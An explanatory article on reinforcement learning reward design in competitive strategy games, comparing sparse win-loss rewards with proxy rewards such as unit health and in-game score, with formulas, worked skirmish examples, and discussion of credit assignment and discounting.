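# Win-loss rewards and proxy rewards such as unit health in competitive games

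## What are win-loss rewards and proxy rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. As the agent acts, it receives numerical rewards, and over many attempts a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. In a competitive game, the designer chooses what to reward. A win-loss reward is given only at the end of a match, typically +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. A proxy reward is based on something measurable that usually goes with winning, such as the remaining health of the agent's units or the in-game score, and is usually given during play.

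The choice between win-loss and proxy rewards matters most in real-time strategy games, where players gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns. Matches are long, and the game software keeps many running totals that a designer could use as rewards.

### One match as a learning problem

StarCraft II, a commercial game from Blizzard Entertainment, is a common test case. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released it as an environment for learning agents, and their paper, *StarCraft II*, lists what a player must do to win: accumulate minerals and gas, construct production buildings, amass an army, and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour. Players can typically see only the parts of the map where they have units, so they must scout to find out what the opponent is doing.

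At each time step of a match, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. In the 2017 environment, the observation is a stack of grids, showing features such as unit types, hit points and ownership, plus some plain numbers such as the amount of minerals in stock. An action might be selecting a group of units or moving them to a point on the screen. The agents in the 2017 experiments acted once every eight game frames, or about 180 times a minute, so a ten-minute match would contain about 1,800 decisions. AlphaStar, the agent with which the company DeepMind reached the top human league in 2019, played on a similar scale. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, count tens of thousands of time steps and thousands of actions in about ten minutes of play. After all these decisions, the match has a single result: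 win, draw or loss.

### Policy, return and value

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Suppose an enemy force appears at the entrance to the agent's base while a dozen of the agent's soldiers stand idle nearby. The policy might give "attack" a probability of 0.7, "retreat" 0.2, and all other actions a combined 0.1. In AlphaStar and most recent agents, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters.

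The reward is the number the agent receives at one time step. With a win-loss reward, the agent receives +1 on the step when the last enemy building is destroyed and 0 on every step before it.

The return is the sum of the rewards over the match, usually with later rewards discounted. Counted from time step *t* in a match of *T* steps, it is

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1}\, r_T$$

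Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. The formula adds up all the rewards to the end of the match, counting the next reward in full, multiplying the one after it by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, set γ to 0.99. At that setting, delaying a win by 100 steps multiplies its value by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

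With a win-loss reward, every term except the last is zero, so the return is $\gamma^{T-t-1} r_T$. If γ is 1, the return is the result of the match, and the average return over many matches equals the share of wins minus the share of losses. A γ below 1 adds a slight preference for quick wins over slow ones and for slow losses over quick ones, which is not part of the game's rules.

A value function is a learned estimate of the future return from a given state. Under a win-loss reward with little discounting, its output should be near 0 at the start of an even match. Once the agent has destroyed the enemy army and kept its own, the output should be close to 1, even though the match may run for several more minutes. Learning algorithms use these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

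Self-play means training the agent in matches against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent in the other base then runs the same policy, and when one side receives +1 the other receives -1. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained this way for Generals.io, a much lighter strategy game on a grid, where a player wins by capturing the cell that holds the opponent's general. One network played both sides, and each update used both sides' moves. In AlphaStar's more elaborate training, the main agents also played against past versions of themselves and specialist agents meant to find their weaknesses.

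### Sparse, proxy and shaped rewards

A sparse reward is zero at almost every step, while a dense reward is nonzero at most steps. The win-loss reward is about as sparse as a reward can be, since it is zero for at least 1,799 of the decisions in the match of 1,800. Sparse rewards also occur outside competitive games. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player can take many actions without receiving any reward.

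The 2017 StarCraft II environment supplied both a win-loss reward and a proxy. Vinyals and colleagues call the final result "the real reward that we care about". The proxy is the Blizzard score, which adds up the player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Human players see it only at the end of a match, but the environment provides it at every step, so the change in score can serve as a reward. Like most proxies, the score correlates with winning "to some extent", as Vinyals and colleagues put it. *Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic Agent for Starcraft II* (2018) describes the same two options, a reward of 1, 0 or -1 at the end of the game or a score that can give continual feedback.

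Most proxy rewards are dense, but a proxy can also be sparse, because "proxy" describes what a reward measures, while "sparse" and "dense" describe when it arrives. *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018) uses a sparse proxy reward. The agent receives it only at the end of the game, and instead of 1 or -1, it is the difference between the two players' in-game scores, divided by the larger score and discounted for game time. Before discounting, an agent that loses with 6,000 points against 8,000 would receive -0.25, and one that loses with 2,000 points against 8,000 would receive -0.75. A win-loss reward would give both agents -1. The paper argues that the first agent plays better, and that the reward should give the learning algorithm this information even while the agent loses every game.

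Researchers also sometimes call a reward "sparse" when it depends on more than winning or losing. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares dense and sparse rewards in StarCraft combat. Its sparse setting omits the term for the enemy's remaining health but still gives 10 points for each enemy death, along with 200 for a win.

To speed up learning, reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to the reward for the real goal. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) uses reward shaping in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game for research. Its game reward combines the final outcome with signals for collecting resources, constructing buildings, attacking and producing military units.

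*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a condition that a shaped reward for a fighting game must meet to be harmless. Whenever policy A beats policy B, A should also collect more of this dense reward than B on average. The text says its own dense reward meets the condition, and that it uses one because the baseline algorithms could not learn to play well from the win-loss rewards of +1 and -1 alone. The condition is demanding because it has to hold for every pair of policies that training might produce, including strange ones that no designer had in mind.

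### Why unit health is an attractive proxy

A unit in a strategy game has a number of hit points. Damage lowers the number, and at zero the unit dies. Total unit health is the sum over all the units on one side, and a health reward is usually computed from the agent's own total minus the enemy's. (The exact formulas vary, and the variations matter.)

A reward based on unit health takes almost no computation, because the game software already tracks hit points, and it needs no human judge. Total health also changes many times within a single fight, so an agent that pulls a wounded unit out of range can benefit within seconds instead of at the end of the match. *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (2018) uses a reward of this type, damage to the enemy minus the agent's own loss of hit points, because a reward for the final result alone would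 be "extremely sparse".

The structure of real-time strategy games also helps explain why counting hit points is a reasonable way to estimate who is ahead. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020), in *AI and Wargaming*, a study for the UK Ministry of Defence, describe these games as "locally continuous", meaning that a small change in a unit's position, health or strength usually leads to a similarly small change in the outcome. In chess, by contrast, moving a pawn by one square can open an attack on the queen and decide the game.

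How reasonable unit health is as a proxy reward depends on the rules of the task. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of separate battles with no economy or construction. A battle ends when all the units of one army have died or time runs out, so reducing the enemy's total health to zero in time is the same as winning. In a full match of StarCraft II, a player wins by destroying buildings, and an army that stays in its base does not win even if it is in perfect health. Health is therefore a much closer proxy for winning in SMAC than in a full match, and applying evidence from one to the other requires some care.

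### Goal, training reward and evaluation measure

The goal, the training reward and the evaluation measure are easy to confuse. The goal is what the designer wants the agent to do, which in a competitive game is to win. The training reward is the number the learning algorithm is designed to increase. The evaluation measure is the number people use to judge the agent after training or during pauses in it. A phrase like "the agent maximises its win rate" could refer to any of the three.

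SMAC shows all three. Samvelyan and colleagues state the goal as the highest possible win rate in each battle. The default training reward gives points for damage dealt and enemy units killed, plus a bonus for winning the battle. For evaluation, they pause training every 10,000 time steps and run 32 test battles in which the agents stop exploring and take the actions they rate highest. The test win rate is the share of these battles in which the agents defeat every enemy unit within the time limit, regardless of how much damage they deal. At the usual 10 points per kill, a team that kills four of five enemies in every test battle and then dies would collect 40 points a battle, plus whatever it earned for damage, but its test win rate would be 0%.

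SMAC also offers a reward of +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, but its creators encourage everyone to use the default reward so that results stay comparable. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) still uses that default. It gives the win rate as the target but trains agents with rewards for damage and kills, plus a 200-point bonus for killing all enemies.

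The goal is the same in the four systems below. The other two columns differ.

| System | Training reward | Evaluation measure |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC agents (Samvelyan and colleagues) | Damage, kills and a bonus for winning | Win rate against the game's built-in AI |
| MicroRTS agent (Leenders and colleagues) | Final outcome plus progress signals, and separate rewards for following commands | Win rate against several opponents, some of them new to the agent |
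| AlphaStar (Vinyals and colleagues) | Match outcomes, in some games with a reward for following a human strategy | Rating on the official online ladder |
| Generals.io agent (Straka and colleagues) | +1 or -1 at the end | Rank on the public ladder and matches against top humans |

A single system can have two training rewards. In the MicroRTS work, one component controls the units and learns from the shaped reward, while another chooses the strategy and learns only from whether the match was won.

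The Generals.io agent comes closest to having its goal, reward and measure match, but they still differ because win rate depends on the opponent. The agent trains against itself and is evaluated against other players, most of which it has not faced before. This difference matters more because skill does not always form a simple ranking. Vinyals and colleagues point out that agents can form cycles, in which A defeats B, B defeats C, and A loses to C. An agent that has learned to beat one set of opponents may therefore do badly against another, even if nothing is wrong with its reward.

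Even a win-loss reward requires the designer to decide how to score draws and time limits. Straka and colleagues stop a Generals.io training game at 2,048 turns and give both players 0, while SMAC counts running out of time as a defeat. A losing agent in Generals.io can therefore improve its return from -1 to 0 by holding out until the limit, but a losing team in SMAC gains nothing by doing so.

A proxy can create a much larger gap than these. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) found that the Blizzard score and the win rate do not always rise together. Goodman and colleagues note that a player must sometimes accept casualties now to take a position that gives an advantage later.

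The win-loss reward arrives only after thousands of decisions. A health or score reward arrives promptly but, unlike the win-loss reward, is an inaccurate guide to winning.

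## Why is the result of a match hard to learn from?

Win-loss rewards match the designer's goal, since an agent that collects more of them wins more matches, but they are hard to learn from. An untrained agent may never win, and when it does, the result doesn't identify which actions were responsible. Discounting can also shrink the reward for early actions almost to zero. A single result contains very little information, and almost none when the opponent is much stronger or much weaker.

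### Finding a first win

Suppose winning a simple game takes eight correct choices in a row, each with ten options. An agent that chooses at random gets all eight right with probability (1/10)⁸, or once in 100 million matches. With a ninth choice, it would win once in a billion. Until the first win, every match ends in a loss, so the agent cannot tell a match with seven correct choices from a match with none.

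A cleverer search would not help much. If the game gives no other clue, the best any algorithm can do is try each of the 100 million sequences at most once. This takes about 50 million matches on average, half the number that random play needs.

Real strategy games have far more than ten options per decision. Vinyals and colleagues put the number of possible actions in their StarCraft II environment at about 10⁸, so picking one particular action at random is about as likely as winning the eight-choice game by choosing at random. But a real game has many winning sequences, because moving a soldier slightly to the left usually makes no difference and several different strategies can succeed. Nobody knows how many sequences win a match of StarCraft II, so researchers have to measure by experiment how hard it is to find a first win.

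In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained ten agents on each of three MicroRTS tasks with sparse rewards. In one task, the only reward was a point for each combat unit the agent produced. To earn its first point, an agent had to harvest resources, build a barracks and then produce a unit there. The agents averaged 0.00 points. The same learning algorithm averaged 9.57 when it also received rewards for the intermediate steps, so it was capable of learning the task.

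In an easier task, agents earned a point for each valid attack, but had to cross the map before they could attack. They averaged 3.30 points, with a standard deviation of 5.04. Three agents scoring 11 and seven scoring 0 would produce exactly this average and standard deviation, and 11 was the highest average that any training method reached. So it seems that a few agents found the reward by luck and learned the task completely, while the rest never found it.

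The hardest task was a full match, with a win-loss reward, against an opponent that chose its actions largely at random. The agents averaged -0.07, so they did no better than break even. In full StarCraft II, the 2017 agents trained on the final result never won a match.

An agent may not learn from its first win. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which the agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. Even after the agent has got through the door by chance while exploring, the learning algorithm still has to link the reward to picking up the key. According to the survey, several standard algorithms often fail to learn from a handful of isolated successes, but improve greatly when they train on those successes more often. It is an open question how high the share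 of successes must be before an algorithm starts to converge on good play.

### Crediting the right actions

Pignatelli and colleagues trace the credit assignment problem to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions involved. Minsky had games such as chess and checkers in mind. He imagined a task with a million decisions and asked whether each could receive a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work where the decisions were largely independent, but that systems of this kind would be weak at solving problems.

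Researchers have since restated the question many times. Some describe it as measuring an action's influence on future rewards, others as asking how much earlier actions contributed to an outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues find that these versions agree in substance, but that the field still lacks a settled mathematical definition of credit. In their formulation, an agent must learn an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience.

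One common family of algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, starts by giving every action in a match equal credit. After a match of *T* steps, the basic version changes the policy in the direction

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters of the policy network, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the parameters that would make this action more probable. The algorithm scales that change by the return $G_t$, so a negative return reverses it.

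With a win-loss reward and no discounting, $G_t$ equals the final reward $r_T$ at every step, so the formula becomes

$$r_T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

After a win, the algorithm raises the probability of every action in the match. If the agent won despite making 50 blunders among 1,800 decisions, each blunder gets the same weight of +1 as the decisive attack. After a loss, the good decisions get the same weight of -1 as the bad ones.

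The method can still work, because good actions turn up slightly more often in wins than in losses, and over enough matches the errors average out. How many matches are enough depends on how much a decision matters. Suppose one option in a certain situation gives a 50% chance of winning and another gives 51%. The agent plays *n* matches with each option and compares the two win rates. For the true difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from noise, *n* must satisfy

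$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{n} + \frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{n}} = 0.01$$

which gives *n* ≈ 20,000 for each option, or 40,000 matches in all. If a match takes 45 minutes, that is about 3.4 years of continuous play. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of the threshold about half the time. The number of matches also grows with the square of the precision required: a difference of half a percentage point takes about 80,000 matches per option, and a tenth of a point takes about two million. Large effects are much cheaper to detect. A decision that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60% stands out after about 200 matches per option.

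One match provides evidence about every decision in it, so the agent does not need a separate set of matches for each. But testing many decisions at once leads to false alarms. If 1,800 decisions made no difference, about 80 would still appear to matter at a threshold of two standard errors. The calculation also assumes that the same situation comes up 40,000 times. In a real-time strategy game, an exact situation hardly ever comes up twice, so the policy network has to treat similar situations alike, and it can be wrong about which ones are similar.

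Huang and Ontañón note that the basic policy-gradient estimate has high variance, so most practical algorithms, including the one in their experiments, compare the return with a learned value function's output instead of using the return directly.

The time between an action and its result makes credit assignment harder still. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two causes of delay. An action may need later actions to make it useful, as a barracks is worthless unless the player then trains soldiers there. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes a similar case outside competitive games, a simulated science task in which an agent must first focus on a living thing and then move it to an orange box in the kitchen. Alternatively, an early action may settle the outcome by itself, but the result arrives only after many decisions that hardly matter. In StarCraft II, for instance, a successful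 early raid might decide the match but leave the winner to spend several minutes destroying the remaining buildings.

Many algorithms give more credit to actions close to the result, on the assumption that recent actions are more likely to have caused it. In the match with the early raid, such an algorithm would reinforce the routine work at the end more than the raid.

Delay and sparsity are different problems, although researchers often treat them as one. When a reward is delayed, the agent's actions may often affect the outcome, but the agent sees the effect late. In a sparse problem, as Pignatelli and colleagues define it, the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, except in a few rare cases. A beginner playing a strong opponent faces both problems, because the result comes only at the end and is almost always a loss however the beginner plays.

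#### Credit in hindsight

In 2019, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a measure of credit that looks back from the result. Pignatelli and colleagues give it as

$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a \mid s, z)}\right) z$$

where *z* is the return at the end, π(a | s) is how often the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, and P(a | s, z) is how often it took that action in the matches that ended with return *z*. If the action is no more common in won matches than in general, it gets no credit for winning.

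Suppose the agent in the earlier example picks each option half the time. The 51% option then appears in about 50.5% of won matches, so its credit for a win is 1 - 0.5/0.505, or about 0.01. This matches the true difference of one percentage point. The formula defines credit precisely, but measuring it still takes tens of thousands of matches because the agent must distinguish a frequency of 50.5% from one of 50%.

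Recent research applies the same idea to language-model agents, in which a large language model carries out a task over many turns, for instance by calling software tools. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical setup in which the model takes a series of actions, gives a final answer and receives a single reward of 0 or 1 for the whole sequence, much like the win-loss reward for a match.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies hindsight to the individual steps of such a sequence. *RELACE* (2026) adds a comparison of two scores that the model gives each action, one in the original situation and one with knowledge of the outcome. An action can score highly in hindsight simply because it was an obvious thing to do, so the hindsight score alone doesn't show whether the action contributed to the result.

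*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes credit for a whole attempt as coarse, and comparisons between single steps as finer but noisier. Its method mixes the two at each step according to how improbable the model's response was. This gave the highest average success rates of the methods compared on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, ALFWorld and WebShop. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) cites a range of related work as support for the view that a reward for the outcome alone is too coarse for long tasks. It also observes that the methods in that work mainly change how an external reward is spread over the steps.

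### Discounting over a long match

The discount factor γ can remove most of the learning signal from the early part of a match. In SMAC and in Huang and Ontañón's experiments, γ is 0.99, so the weight of a future reward halves every 69 actions, or about every 23 seconds for an agent that acts 180 times a minute.

A match with 2,500 actions lasts about 14 minutes at this pace. A win that counts as 1 at the last action counts as 0.99²⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹, at the first. The policy-gradient formula multiplies the update for the opening move by this number, so in practice the algorithm learns how to play the end of the match and ignores the beginning. Yet the opening includes decisions, such as which units to build, whose consequences may appear only when the armies meet much later, as Vinyals and colleagues point out.

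Making the reward larger does not solve the problem. A reward of 100 billion for a win would raise the signal at the first action to about 1, but the signal at the last action would be 100 billion. The ratio between them depends only on γ and the number of steps.

The setting of γ matters even more in Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that defeated the world champions in 2019. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions a second, or about 20,000 a match. The paper gives about 80 moves for a game of chess and 150 for Go.

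With so many steps, γ is hard to read at a glance, since 0.999 and 0.9999 look alike but have very different effects. Berner and colleagues therefore convert it to a horizon in game time,

$$H = \frac{\Delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

where Δ is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds in this case. A reward that lies a time *D* in the future keeps a weight of about $e^{-D/H}$. With a 180-second horizon, a 45-minute match is 15 horizons long, so the weight of a win at the first decision is about e⁻¹⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁷.

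| Horizon | γ | Weight of a win at the first decision of a 45-minute match |
|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 0.99926 | 0.0000003 |
| 6 minutes | 0.99963 | 0.0006 |
| 12 minutes | 0.99981 | 0.02 |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 0.47 |

Lengthening the horizon from three minutes to an hour makes the signal at the first decision more than a million times larger. Berner and colleagues used the one-hour horizon for an experiment in which the match result was the only reward. They could use much shorter horizons for most of their training because the agent also received frequent rewards during play.

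They also took a skilled agent that had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer horizons. Its win rate against its earlier self kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, though by less each time. They conclude that the algorithm could assign credit correctly over these periods. The experiment is weaker evidence about learning from results alone, because the agent still received its other rewards throughout.

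Designers do not simply set γ to 1, even though a long horizon helps, because a longer horizon also adds noise. The return that follows an action then includes more of the later events, most of which have nothing to do with that action. Pignatelli and colleagues note that the variance of the observed outcome grows with time, because both the game and the policy contain randomness. A high γ lets the result count toward the return for the opening moves, but that result also depends on thousands of later decisions.

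### At most one bit per match

Information theory puts a limit on how much an agent can learn from the reward for one match. If the agent wins with probability *p* and there are no draws, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The result of a match without draws carries the most information when *p*, the agent's probability of winning, is 0.5. It then carries exactly one bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If draws are possible, the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, reached only when all three results are equally likely. Spread over a match with 1,800 decisions, one bit is less than 0.0006 bits per decision.

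In the eight-choice game, identifying the winning sequence among 100 million takes about 27 bits, so 27 matches would be enough if each result provided the maximum of one bit. But with a one in 100 million chance of winning, the agent can predict a loss with near certainty, so the result of a match provides only about 0.0000003 bits.

For a single decision within a match, the relevant quantity is the amount of information that the choice of action gives about the return. Arumugam and colleagues turned this into a definition of sparsity in 2021, which Pignatelli and colleagues adopt. A problem is ε-information-sparse if

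$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( P(Z \mid s, a) \,\|\, P(Z \mid s) \big) \right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here *Z* is the return, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the predicted distribution of returns changes once one knows which action the agent took. The definition averages this change over the situations and actions that occur under a policy, and uses the policy with the highest average. If ε is tiny, then even under that policy, one learns almost nothing about the result, on average, from knowing the agent's action.

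When a player chooses between a 50% and a 51% chance of winning, and takes each option half the time, each match result provides about 0.00007 bits of information about that decision. Accumulating one bit would take roughly 14,000 matches, which is consistent with the earlier estimate that telling the options apart takes tens of thousands of matches.

Doubts about learning from match results are as old as the credit assignment problem. Minsky quoted Allen Newell, who had worked on early chess programs and thought it extremely doubtful that "win, lose or draw" contained enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. Newell proposed dividing the problem into subgoals and reinforcing each one separately, and Minsky agreed. Modern proxy rewards follow similar reasoning. *TRACE* (2026) applies it to language-model agents, adding feedback after individual turns so that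 an agent can learn from partial progress as well as final success or failure.

Newell's doubt was too strong as a prediction about what is possible. The Generals.io agent that Straka and colleagues trained learned from a win-loss reward alone. This worked partly because a modern simulator can play far more matches than anyone could in 1961. The one-bit limit also applies only to the reward. OpenAI Five observed about 16,000 values at every step, including the health and position of each visible unit, and an agent can learn a great deal from such observations about what tends to happen next in a game. But the observations don't show which events are good for the agent. It has to learn that from the reward, and a win-loss reward provides at most one bit per match.

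### Opponents that are too strong or too weak

The choice of opponent also matters under the information formula, because it affects the agent's win rate. An agent that wins half its matches gets one bit of information from each result. It gets 0.47 bits at a win rate of 90% or 10%, 0.08 bits at 99% or 1%, and none if it always wins or always loses.

The policy-gradient formula leads to the same conclusion. An agent that loses every match receives -1 every time, so the algorithm pushes down the probability of whatever the agent happened to do. These pushes cancel out on average, because

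$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

When an agent loses every match, the algorithm cannot make all of its actions less probable, because their probabilities must add up to 1. It lowers the probability of common actions more often than that of rare ones, but the size of each change also depends on the action's probability, and on average the changes cancel. They don't cancel exactly in a finite set of matches, so the policy still changes, but only at random. The same is true of an agent that always wins, with the signs reversed.

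Near these extremes, learning is possible but slow. In the earlier example, the better option raised the chance of winning by a fiftieth, from 50% to 51%. Against a much stronger opponent, the same proportional increase might be from 1% to 1.02%, and each option would then need about two million matches instead of 20,000.

Matches without any reward may also harm training. Huang and Ontañón found that one of their agents sometimes failed to learn a useful policy. They suspected that training on too many matches with zero reward caused the policy to settle too early on a narrow set of actions. They tested a version that skipped the update whenever a batch of play contained no reward, but the results were inconclusive. Skipping helped in some settings and hurt in others, and it did not help the agents trained on the sparse reward alone.

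To measure the skill of new versions of OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues played them against a pool of older agents of known skill, and tried to avoid opponents that a new version would beat less than 15% or more than 85% of the time. The paper doesn't present these limits as a rule for training, but the reasoning is the same, since a predictable result also provides little information about an agent's skill when rating it. A match at either limit still yields about 0.6 bits of information.

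Self-play keeps the two sides at roughly equal strength, but this does not guarantee useful results at the start of training. If neither untrained copy has learned to finish a match, they may repeatedly reach the time limit and both receive 0. A reward based on unit health would distinguish the matches in which one side destroyed half of the other's army from those in which neither fired a shot.

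## How does a reward based on unit health work?

A health reward is calculated from the change in units' hit points at each step. A designer can count the agent's own health, the enemy's or both, and can add bonuses for kills and for winning. These choices determine which behaviour earns the most reward.

### The main forms

Let $H_t$ be the total health of the agent's units after step *t*, and let $E_t$ be the total health of the enemy's units. The own-health reward is the change in the agent's total:

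$$r_t = H_t - H_{t-1}$$

This reward is never above zero unless units can heal, so an agent can reach the best possible total by keeping its army out of every fight. Attacking helps only if it stops an enemy that would have done damage later.

The damage reward counts only what the enemy loses:

$$r_t = E_{t-1} - E_t$$

This reward encourages the agent to attack even if it takes heavy losses. Losing a unit lowers the agent's total reward only because that unit can no longer deal damage.

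The health-difference reward combines the two:

$$r_t = (H_t - E_t) - (H_{t-1} - E_{t-1})$$

The agent now gains from an exchange of fire only when the enemy loses more health than the agent does. If both players receive this reward, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as with the win-loss reward.

Many designers add bonuses to one of these rewards, most often to the damage reward:

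$$r_t = (E_{t-1} - E_t) + b_{\text{kill}}\, K_t + b_{\text{win}}\, W_t$$

Here $K_t$ is the number of enemy units that die on step *t*, and $W_t$ is 1 on the step when the agent wins and 0 otherwise. The win bonus rewards the goal itself, and the kill bonus encourages the agent to finish off one unit instead of wounding several. Finishing off a unit usually helps, because a unit with 1 hit point left does as much damage as a healthy one. OpenAI Five's reward gave each hit point more weight when a hero had few left.

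All four formulas use changes in health. If the agent instead received the current difference $H_t - E_t$ at every step, it would keep collecting reward while it was ahead, so it could get more reward by leaving the last enemy alive than by winning.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, used a measure similar to the health difference. The program judged positions by a weighted sum of features. The most important was piece advantage, which compared the number of pieces on each side and gave kings extra weight. Samuel fixed the weight of this term while the program adjusted others, so improving its piece advantage became the program's working goal. Like the health difference, piece advantage gives an estimate of who is ahead long before the game ends.

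### Why the rewards add up to the final margin

Over a match of *T* steps, the health-difference rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[(H_t - E_t) - (H_{t-1} - E_{t-1})\big] = (H_T - E_T) - (H_0 - E_0)$$

When the rewards are summed, each health difference between the first and the last is added at its own step and subtracted at the next, so it cancels. The total is the final difference minus the initial one. If both armies start with the same total health and fight until one is dead, the winner's total reward is its remaining health, and the loser's is minus that number.

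When the agent starts with less health than the enemy, its total reward can be positive even if it loses. An agent that starts with 60 health against 100 and loses to an enemy with 30 health left gets -30 + 40 = +10. A win with 10 health left would give 10 + 40 = +50. The positive reward for losing does no harm by itself, because the same 40 points are added however the agent plays.

The cancellation also covers healing. If the agent takes 10 health off an enemy, lets it recover and then takes off the same 10 again, the reward is +10, -10 and +10, so the detour earns nothing extra. With a discount factor below 1 the terms no longer cancel exactly, since a hit now counts for more than the same hit later. (The theorem on when added rewards leave the best strategy unchanged requires a correction for this.)

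### A worked skirmish

Suppose side A has four units with 20 health each, and side B has two units with 40 each. Every unit deals 10 damage per volley. Both sides fire at once, and each side concentrates on one target.

In the first volley, A's four units deal 40 damage and kill one of B's units, while B's two units deal 20 and kill one of A's. In the second, A's three remaining units take 30 health from B's last unit, which deals 10 damage to one of them. In the third, B's last unit has 10 health left and dies, but its shot kills the unit it wounded earlier. A wins with two unhurt units.

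| | A's health | B's health | Difference | A's health-difference reward | A's win-loss reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 | 0 | | |
| Volley 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 | +20 | 0 |
| Volley 2 | 50 | 10 | 40 | +20 | 0 |
| Volley 3 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | +1 |

A's rewards add up to 40, its remaining health. With the win-loss reward, A would learn nothing until the third volley. With the health difference, A learns after the first volley that the exchange went well, and B learns from its reward of -20 that it went badly.

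The other formulas give different numbers for the same battle:

| Reward for A | Volley 1 | Volley 2 | Volley 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own health | -20 | -10 | -10 | -40 |
| Health difference | +20 | +20 | 0 | +40 |
| Damage | +40 | +30 | +10 | +80 |
| Damage, plus 10 per kill and 200 for winning | +50 | +30 | +220 | +300 |

Under the own-health reward, A would have scored higher by running away and collecting 0. Under the damage reward, A gets 80 for any victory, however many units it loses. Under the health-difference reward, A gets 0 for the volley that wins the battle, because each side loses 10 health. A would also have received 0 for retreating out of range at that point, so a bonus for winning is useful even alongside the health difference.

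Now suppose A splits its fire evenly in the first volley. Both of B's units survive with 20 health, and the totals are again 60 and 40, so A still receives +20. But B now has two units shooting instead of one. In the second volley, A deals 30 damage, killing one unit and wounding the other, and loses 20 health, for a reward of +10. The third volley again gives 0, and A wins with 30 health instead of 40.

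A win-loss reward would be +1 in both versions. The health difference distinguishes them, but one volley late, because the mistake in the first volley lowers the reward in the second. The agent still has a credit assignment problem, but over a much shorter span than in a match with thousands of decisions.

### Health rewards in early StarCraft research

In *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (2016), Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues trained agents for small battles in the original StarCraft, such as 15 Marines against 16. They describe damage inflicted minus damage taken as a natural reward for such battles. When nothing heals, this is the same as the health-difference reward.

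Usunier and colleagues found that, without a correction, the learning algorithm concentrates on the large rewards at the start of the battle, because a volley from 31 Marines changes far more health than a volley from the last four. They therefore divide the remaining return by a scale factor, which can be the number of units still alive. In the skirmish, A's remaining return is 40 before the first volley, with six units on the field, and 20 before the second, with four. Dividing by the number of units gives 6.7 and 5.

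Even so, frequent rewards did not make the battles easy to learn. In the battle of 15 Marines against 16, two standard learning algorithms won 13% and 19% of 1,000 test battles, while the new algorithm Usunier and colleagues proposed won 79%. A hand-written rule that made every unit attack the closest enemy won 81%. Some failures came from poor coordination. One standard algorithm learned to concentrate fire on a single target, but its Marines bumped into each other on the way there.

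Later researchers changed how much each side's health counts. Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, used the average loss per unit instead of the total:

$$r_t = \frac{E_{t-1} - E_t}{M} - \frac{H_{t-1} - H_t}{N}$$

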